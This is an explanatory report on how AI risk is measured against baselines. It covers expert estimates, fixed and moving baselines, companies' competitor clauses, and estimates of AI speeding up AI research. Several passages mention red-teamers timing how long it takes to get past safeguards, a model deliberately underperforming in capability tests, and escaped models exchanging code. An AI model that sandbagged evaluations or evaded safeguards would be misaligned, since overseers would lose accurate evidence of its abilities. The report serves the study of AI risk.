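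Given the rise, heavy use of AI is more likely than not, but far from certain, because scams sometimes rise for other reasons. The 20% is the baseline in this calculation. If it were 50%, the revised probability would be only 34%.

Networks can also combine expert opinion with data. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, using a larger number for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert says that 5% of attacks succeed, and analysts give this the weight of 100 cases, five of them successes. If they then observe 20 successes in 200 real attacks, the combined estimate is 25 in 300, or 8.3%. If they had given the expert's estimate the weight of 1,000 cases, the combined estimate would be 70 in 1,200, or 5.8%. The method works well if confident experts are usually right, but an overconfident expert's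 estimate can outweigh a lot of real evidence.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how such a network might look, with nodes for realistic messages, personal targeting, automation and the number of attacks. The evidence they collected also shows how much the measured benefit of AI depends on the baseline. In one experiment, an automated system researched people online and wrote messages to them, and 54% clicked on the link. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. The system would therefore be four and a half times as effective for a criminal who now sends the same email to everyone. A gang that already employs a skilled writer would mainly save labour.

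The number of phishing attacks is harder to interpret. An industry group counted about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. But ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022, and many other things changed in those five years. Analysts can add nodes to the network for the other causes, but they still have to decide how strong each one is. The network keeps those decisions consistent and visible, but it does not provide evidence for them.

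Modelling the baseline helps analysts decide what to measure next. By changing one input at a time, they can see which uncertain figure most affects the result. For example, an expensive trial to measure how often novices succeed is worth paying for only if the result changes substantially depending on whether that rate is 2% or 10%.

Keeping a network current takes steady work, and Jackson and colleagues warn that its structure may need revising as well as its numbers. They also note that security companies, whose reports supply many of the baselines, may exaggerate the threats their products address. They suggest testing a network's accuracy by giving it only the data available before a known attack and checking whether it predicts the attack.

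### Estimating time instead of probability

Some analysts find it easier to estimate what an attack costs than how likely it is to succeed. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Rodriguez and others that draws on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents. Experts identify the bottlenecks, the steps that use at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and researchers measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because cost combines time, money and knowledge, but they accept that cost gives a simpler idea of uplift.

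The time it takes to get past safeguards is also a natural measure of their strength. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and others, describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. It then uses the estimate in an "uplift model" to calculate how much the extra effort discourages misuse.

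The following invented figures show the reasoning. A dangerous project takes a novice 200 hours without AI and 100 hours with an unrestricted model. Getting past the safeguards takes another 60 hours, so the project takes 160 hours with the model as released. Of every 100 people who start, 10 would keep going for 200 hours, 15 for 160 hours and 30 for 100 hours.

| Situation | Hours needed | People who finish | Added by AI |
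|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 10 | – |
| AI without safeguards | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| AI with safeguards | 160 | 15 | 5 |

The safeguards remove three-quarters of the added risk. If someone published a trick that cut the 60 hours to five, most of that protection would be gone, and the developer could tell from the time alone. An estimate in hours is therefore a useful warning signal after a model's release.

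Testers can measure the 60 hours directly. But the developer also needs to know how long the project takes without AI and how many people would persist that long, and both are baselines. If everyone who started were determined enough to work for 200 hours, neither the model nor the safeguards would change how many people finished. With this method, the developer estimates how long people would persist instead of whether they would succeed. That may be easier to discuss, but it is hardly easier to measure in people planning an attack.

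### Reporting an estimate honestly

Readers of a safety report need to know when a baseline is an estimate. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, uses a hypothetical Delphi panel to illustrate how a developer could justify a reference point other than a human baseline. The example is not evidence about any real model.

Readers would learn very little from a real panel's average estimate alone. They would also need to know who the experts were, what tools the experts were told to assume people had, and how much the answers differed before and after the discussion. If asked "How many novices would succeed?", one expert may picture novices with a textbook and another may picture novices with last year's chatbot. Their answers could then differ even if they agreed about everything else.

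STREAM also warns developers about comparing their models only with other models. Jackson and colleagues make a similar criticism of companies' cyber thresholds. If each model only has to resemble the last one, growing danger can look like ordinary progress. An expert estimate of what people can do without AI, even an uncertain one, at least gives the comparison a starting point outside the series of models.

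### How far to trust the experts

This approach depends on whether experts can make these estimates reasonably well. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is one of the few direct tests of this. The forecast for the internet group was too high, but the group was small enough that chance could explain the gap. The forecast for the group with language models was about five times the actual result, an error far too large for chance to explain.

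The experts' serious mistake was therefore in predicting how well people using AI would do. This is a concern for SaferAI's method, because its baseline can be checked against past incidents but its estimate of AI's effect depends almost entirely on judgement. But one trial can't show that experts generally overestimate AI. This one tested novices doing practical biology, and cybersecurity specialists may understand much better how hacking tests relate to real attacks.

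An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain and to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured whether experts on the cyber panel did this, using a correlation that would be 1 if an expert's ranges widened perfectly in line with their distance from the group. The average was 0.38, and individual scores went from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline they had been shown, apparently because they overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Agreement with the group doesn't show that an estimate is right, since the whole group may be wrong.

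The experts' answers varied more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The least certain estimates are therefore those for future models, which a trial cannot cover.

Replacing the experts with an AI model is much cheaper, but its estimates can differ greatly from theirs. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors together, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but if the human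 experts were, the estimated losses in the other eight scenarios are probably too low. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because five roles played by the same model are likely to share its mistakes.

Some errors would not show up in the final range. Murray and colleagues give the example of testers who fail to bring out a model's full abilities, perhaps because the model is deliberately underperforming. Every factor that depends on the test score would then be too low, and the simulation would produce a confident but wrong answer. Experts are also asked for average losses, which makes it easy to understate rare attacks that do exceptional damage, so Murray and colleagues recommend estimating those separately. Their cyber models also leave out improvements in defence, which could make the estimated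 losses too high.

The best remedy is to make predictions that events can prove wrong. SaferAI hopes to publish forecasts of the results of uplift trials before the trials take place. One of its ransomware models predicts a large rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and companies that monitor cybercrime should be able to detect a rise that large. Even if they did, it would be hard to prove that AI caused it, because AI models and attacks are both changing quickly.

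Researchers can correct their estimates for common crimes with each year's new data, but biological attacks are too rare for that. Twenty years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 14%. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

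## Should the baseline stay fixed or move as other models are released?

Anyone who measures or estimates a baseline must also choose its date. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023, so it stays fixed. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that do most to increase risk, so it moves whenever a company releases a more dangerous model. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

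Like the earlier choice between a search engine and a closed model, the choice of baseline date can reverse the verdict on a new model. Suppose that 2% of attempts at some attack succeed with the tools of 2023, 10% with the best model that anyone can download today, and 11% with the new model. The new model is nine percentage points above the fixed 2023 baseline, a measure of how much the danger has grown since then, but only one point above the moving baseline, a measure of how much its release would add.

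### The case for each baseline

The Frontier Model Forum considers a fixed baseline consistent and clear. With a fixed baseline, a company can't make its model look safer by waiting for a rival to release a worse one, and readers can compare reports written years apart. It also shows the full eight-point increase in risk between 2023 and today, even if no company added more than a small part of it.

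The Forum also warns that a company that keeps to the standards of 2023 may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and may be unable to continue without industry-wide standards. Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the example above, safeguards that keep the new model away from attackers would prevent at most one success per hundred attempts, because attackers could download the older model instead.

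Success rates can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the success rate without AI from 2% to 4%, anyone comparing against the 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute the extra two percentage points to AI. A threshold based on 2023 can also become saturated, as the virology test did.

A moving baseline avoids these problems because a company can't undo its rivals' releases and can only decide whether to add its own. The Forum's main worry about this approach is "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one.

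### How small steps add up

Suppose that a company may release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than 10%. Ten releases in a row each raise it by 8%, so all ten pass. But each increase applies to a risk that the earlier releases have already raised:

1.08¹⁰ = 2.16

The total risk has more than doubled. With a fixed baseline, the second release would have failed, because its risk was about 17% above the starting point (1.08 × 1.08 ≈ 1.17).

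A company can also pass the test by taking smaller steps. One release that raises the risk by 17% would fail, but two releases that raise it by 8% each would pass, and the total increase would be about the same. The risk grows faster with more companies. If ten companies each raise it by 1% a month, it rises by about 10.5% in a month and more than triples in a year.

Small steps are also very hard to detect. Suppose an 8% increase raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 5% to 5.4%. By the usual formula for trial size, researchers would need about 48,000 people per group to detect it. After ten such releases the rate would be 10.8%, and they could detect the whole rise with about 340 people per group. A company that ran a trial of that size before each release, and compared each model only with the last, would probably find no significant difference in any of the ten trials.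 A fixed baseline makes the accumulated change much easier to detect, as long as researchers can still recreate the conditions of 2023.

Risk creep is not inevitable, because the arithmetic leaves out anything that reduces the risk. If better defences cut the risk by 8% after each release, it would stay about level. But a company that compares each model only with the latest alternatives can't tell whether this is happening.

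The Forum adds that an irresponsible company could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Other companies could then relax their safeguards and still claim to add little risk.

### Matching a competitor's weaker safeguards

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, examined this possibility in October 2025. By then thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and at least six of them referred directly or indirectly to competitors' models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so through the threshold wordings described earlier, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said more openly that their safeguards could depend on what competitors do.

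It is unusual to let a safety baseline loosen because competitors have released riskier models. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which keeps standards from falling. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Loosening the baseline is a clear example of a broader problem that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which is that emerging safety practices for advanced AI are often out of line with established risk management.

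Before a company can claim that relaxing its safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged, Williams and colleagues say, it must make three judgements:

1. The competitor's model has crossed a capability threshold. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. For a competitor's model, they may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.
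2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not see measures taken before release. Two different techniques can also give the same protection.
3. Relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company has to define "meaningfully", then work out which safeguards it could weaken and by how much.

Even if a company had an 80% chance of getting each judgement right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate its competitor's model and underestimate its competitor's safeguards. Both mistakes would justify spending less on its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would make these judgements.

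### When the total risk stays the same

For deliberate misuse, the third judgement depends on at least three conditions: attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. An attacker may use a famous model because they have never heard of the more dangerous one, or may lack the computing power to run an open model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone.

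An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. A hundred people attempt an attack, each with a 10% chance of success using a model without safeguards and a 2% chance otherwise. One company's model already has no safeguards, and a second company is considering removing its own.

| Situation | Expected successes before | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows about the first model and can use it | 10 | 10 |
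| Only half know about it and can use it | 6 | 10 |
| Everyone can use it, but using both models raises the chance to 15% | 10 | 15 |

The second company's argument is correct only in the top row.

Accidents work differently because the people harmed are not looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues' examples are chatbots that offer harmful health advice or worsen a user's mental illness. If a poorly protected chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, a company with 100 million users would seriously harm about 100 people by lowering its protection to that level. A competitor's poor safeguards would not reduce that number.

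The argument is even weaker for loss of human control over AI systems. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second model with the same chance nearly doubles the total risk. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which would make the total risk higher than the sum of the separate risks.

A company has the strongest case for matching a competitor when the danger is misuse, the competitor's model is free to download, and attackers already know how to use it. It has almost no case when the danger comes from accidents by its own users or from the model itself.

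### What the companies' clauses say

A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that a competitor's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The clause drew criticism when it came out (Fortune, 2025).

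The promise to stay more protective than the competitor would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 55% and keep its promise, even though nine times as many attempts would get through. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and it depends on the hardest of the three judgements to make.

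Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still allowed itself to lower the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It argued that some protections benefit society only if all relevant companies adopt them.

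In 2023, Anthropic's exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

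The exception applied to a firm commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main reason was a collective action problem. If careful companies stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful would take the lead. GovAI also reports that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to pause, and that this contributed to the change.

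Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the new approach. The company separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its commitments about competitors now apply in three situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
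- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so.
- One competitor has introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The old clause allowed Anthropic to drop a commitment if a competitor was careless. The new clauses commit Anthropic when it is ahead or when its competitors are careful. The practical effect may be similar, since one careless company with a highly capable model is enough to stop the commitment that depends on careful competitors from applying. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other situations.

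The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use its competitors' risks to justify its own. In its regular risk reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and acknowledge it when significant, even if its own addition is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its marginal risk is low, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

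Anthropic still uses a fixed baseline in places. In its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. So the company may compare a model with what was available in 2023 to decide whether it is dangerous, and with what is available now to decide how to respond.

A fixed baseline can be less cautious than a moving one. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for AI to help double the rate of progress compared with past rates. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its past rate without AI, but AI tools keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that this would not count, because a steady rate gives little reason to expect an acceleration. Comparing with past rates suits a threshold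 meant to detect runaway progress, but it would hide a large contribution from AI.

OpenAI's position is changing too. In August 2026 it began rewriting its framework after a breach at the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, still applied the April 2025 framework. The company has recently acted more strictly than the competitor clause would require. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI made such choices even though they put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable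 standards.

### The argument against marginal risk itself

Some critics would stop using marginal risk for decisions of this kind. They compare an AI company to a laboratory that does risky virus research with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make its conduct acceptable. Likewise, the conduct of other AI companies is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives, and companies that rely on it have less reason to agree on limits.

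The example is a better objection to careless uses of marginal risk than to the idea itself. Two such laboratories have a combined monthly risk of 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first, and anyone who calculated marginal risk correctly would condemn both.

The critics also argue that, because only about three to ten companies develop the most advanced AI, each should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If the total is a high chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much. One reply is that this division fails when the risk from each company is very large, because the catastrophe would probably happen even without any one of them. Suppose each company has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, the first such system decides the outcome, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe. The table compares this extreme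 case with one in which each company independently carries a 1% risk.

| Number of companies | Total if each carries 1% | Added by the last company | Total in the extreme case | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

When each risk is small, the critics' division works well, and the third company adds about a third of the total risk. In the extreme case, it adds less than a thirtieth. The critics accept both this correction and the point that companies using similar technology may fail for the same reason, which would further reduce the risk each one adds.

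But the correction makes their main objection stronger, because a new company's marginal risk looks smallest when the total risk is highest. In the extreme case, a rule that allowed any company to add up to three percentage points would stop the first company but let the third one through, when the total risk was already above 86%.

Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who inhales asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable, because otherwise none of them would be responsible for the harm they caused together.

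Defenders of AI companies reply instead that these companies justify their work by saying that taking part makes a good outcome more likely, not that they add only a little risk. Anthropic, for example, argues that without it the least careful companies would take the lead. If this is right, the world would be more dangerous without Anthropic, so its marginal risk is negative. But nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and every company has a reason to believe that it is the responsible one. The critics add that such calculations assume the other companies would behave the same either way, when one more competitor may lead all of them to take more risks.

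They also point out that if a single project is already extremely dangerous, its own developers should not want to take the risk. Each company would then prefer to hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. This problem is easier to solve than one in which each company gains by going ahead whatever the others do, because companies that can verify each other's restraint have no reason to break an agreement.

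### Evidence that would settle the question

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use. Developers could also report results against both a fixed and a moving baseline, though this would require a larger trial. One group of participants would have the tools of 2023, a second would have the best tools available today, and a third would have today's tools plus the new model. The difference between the first and third groups would show the accumulated risk, and the difference between the second and third would show what the new model adds. Keeping the first group away from newer AI would be difficult, but open models from 2023 remain available to anyone who saved a copy.

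Tracking the combined risk is harder because no company can see all of it. Chen and Alaga want developers to be more open about the factors that affect risk and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that each developer could commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough about its safeguards to make this possible. Such a commitment would stop a single company from falling behind, but it would weaken if the industry's standards did, so someone would still need to compare the combined risk with a fixed limit.

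Companies would also need a common measure of ability. OpenAI has proposed shared standards that would apply whenever a model passes a set level, so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. To measure ability, it favours combining perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

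The most useful missing evidence is about what attackers do after a company blocks them. Companies could share information about banned users, under suitable privacy rules, to see how many reappear on a competitor's service. Testers could also check whether two models together can complete dangerous tasks that neither can complete alone. If most blocked attackers give up, a company that weakens its safeguards to match a competitor's will cause harm that its original safeguards would have prevented. If most switch to another service, one company's safeguards achieve little against misuse, and only limits that apply to every developer would reduce total misuse.

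## Capabilities with no human or historical precedent

Two concerns about AI have no historical baseline. One is that AI systems will speed up AI research, so that each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner. The other is that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, will do something harmful that nobody requested. Older harms such as scams and network break-ins do have a baseline, even if nobody has measured it well, because criminals committed them long before chatbots existed.

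### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Faster research, though not harmful in itself, is a concern because a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to put safeguards in place, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anthropic therefore has a threshold for a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI.

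A company can measure the pace of progress at least roughly, but to attribute a change in that pace to AI, it must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Other factors also drive progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year.

Suppose that progress now runs at twice its past pace. Four very different situations could produce that result:

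| Pace without AI (past pace = 1) | Pace observed | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | Nothing, because extra staff and chips explain the whole doubling |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | Progress a third faster |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | The whole doubling |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Progress four times as fast as it would have been |

The company sees only the middle column. Even the bottom row is plausible, since steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required more and more research effort.

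In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for acceleration and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Substitution is easier to check, because Anthropic can give the model and its own engineers the same work. Checking acceleration requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

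### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Much of what companies have published so far measures how much work AI does rather than how much sooner the work gets finished.

Code is the clearest example. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people still have to review the code, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

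overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − share of time) + share of time ÷ speed-up of that part]

If writing code once took 40% of the time on a research project and AI made it eight times faster, the project would go about 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ [0.60 + 0.05]). Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that rated Claude too generously would inflate every month's figure, but it would produce such a steep rise only if it also became more generous over time. A harder problem is that the index would count a project the same way whether a person might have finished it just as quickly or nobody might have had time to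 start it.

### A feedback loop with an unmeasured link

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody and bought no more chips. This differs from Anthropic's test, which is whether AI doubles the pace of progress, because the pace could double and then stay constant.

Their calculation follows a loop. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which reach the same ability with less computing power. They assume that tripling the effort eventually triples the efficiency. Tripling the efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A more capable model then makes research more productive, which is equivalent to more effort. The loop sustains itself if those seven points are enough to triple the effort again:

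return to research × gain in effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is 1 because effort and efficiency grow at the same rate. The last term is 6.5. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a "unit" of efficiency is a 2.7-fold increase. The gain in effort per index point therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured that gain, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 is roughly 4). This is below the 15% needed, although Cunningham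 and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is ten times. Using that estimate, with research effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the threshold is higher than 15%. The finding that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but the data are also compatible with the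 opposite conclusion.

### The control group that stopped cooperating

The 9% estimate starts from little or no benefit from AI in early 2025. That starting point is based partly on METR's first trial with software developers, for which METR collected data between February and June 2025. When METR tried again later that year, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The second trial covered 143 code repositories, and the developers had a median of ten years' experience. METR let them choose their own tasks, which made the work realistic but also let them avoid the control condition. One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20.

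An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has eight ordinary tasks, each taking two hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and two more tasks like the ones that developer avoided.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 56 | 18.4 | 67% |
| Only the eight ordinary ones | 16 | 14.4 | 10% |

Randomisation can't correct this bias, because the missing tasks were never in the trial.

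The time measurements were also becoming less reliable. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task took. Some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. Some also took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI. Because of these differences, hours per task no longer measured the same thing in both conditions.

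METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to take part, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. Even with fixed tasks, the trial would still miss developers who refuse to take part at all.

Another option is to estimate results for the missing tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a forum post, does this with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%. This figure is not meant as a best guess. It assumes that the missing cases resemble the most favourable ones in the trial, but the developer's 20-hour tasks suggest that some missing cases were far more favourable.

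METR published a survey in May 2026 instead of another trial, The Next Web reported. A survey is easy to repeat, but developers in the first trial said AI had made them more productive when it had slowed them down. Self-reports can be wrong about the direction of an effect as well as its size. The figures range from a 20% speed-up to a fourfold gain. They cover different people and models, but without a control group it is hard to say how much of the gap is real.

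### Comparing developers with their own past

Researchers can get around the refusals by using old work records, which don't require anyone to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes that developers submit for approval). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from January 2024 to April 2026 to compare the output of 802 developers before and after they began using AI.

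A plain before-and-after comparison would credit AI with everything else that changed in those 28 months. The company was starting new projects, and its engineers knew that management was counting their pull requests. He and colleagues therefore compared developers who adopted AI with developers whose use of AI did not change in the same months. Suppose a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting AI, while the comparison group goes from 8 to 10. The developer's output is 1.5 times as high and the group's is 1.25 times as high. Dividing out the 25% increase that affected everyone gives an estimated AI effect of 1.5 ÷ 1.25, or 1.2 times.

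By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, doubling after roughly nine months. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

The adjustment removes changes that affected everyone equally, but not the effect of a developer starting to use AI in the same month as a project that suits it. Adoption also wasn't random. Early adopters already had much higher output than their colleagues. Only 113 of the 564 developers in the main estimate never adopted AI, and they worked alongside people who did. The load on each code reviewer doubled, which could have slowed everyone's work, including the comparison group's. As more people adopt AI, this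 kind of control group disappears too.

He and colleagues consider the results strong evidence that AI raised output, but not a precise measure of how much. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it didn't limit its developers' use of AI tools. And they could not separate the effects of three generations of models, because the records don't show which model a developer used. The study therefore can't be used to estimate the gain from each improvement in capability, which Cunningham and colleagues need.

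### Records of AI research worth keeping now

Some baselines survive because people kept records for other purposes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations and uses the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, as its control period. Its methods for detecting AI matched no pull requests from that quarter. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests had traceable signs of AI.

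The study then tracks how often a second person reviewed the code. Among heavily automated contributors, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so some of the larger drop came from changes in which repositories were in the data. Anyone saving a baseline should record which people and projects it covers, so that later researchers can follow the same ones.

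Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish without much difficulty. The most useful items are the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending among staff, data and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would show whether a shortage of computing power could hold research back even if AI supplied unlimited labour.

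It would take an experiment to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, the missing link in the feedback loop. Researchers who refuse to give up AI might agree to use an older model for a few weeks, if the company still has one running. The company could randomly assign some staff to the older model and the rest to a new one that scores ten points higher on the capabilities index. If productivity rises 9% per point, the second group would be about 2.4 times as productive as the first; at 15% per point, it would be four times as productive. A fairly small trial could distinguish between these results. A few weeks would probably be too short to capture the full benefit, though, because He and colleagues found that gains grow over months of use.

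Of the four positions, only estimation currently gives a usable answer about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and that answer is a wide range. Studies that measure people could narrow the range by using a control group with older models instead of one with no AI. Comparing each model only with the one before it would tend to hide a gradual acceleration.

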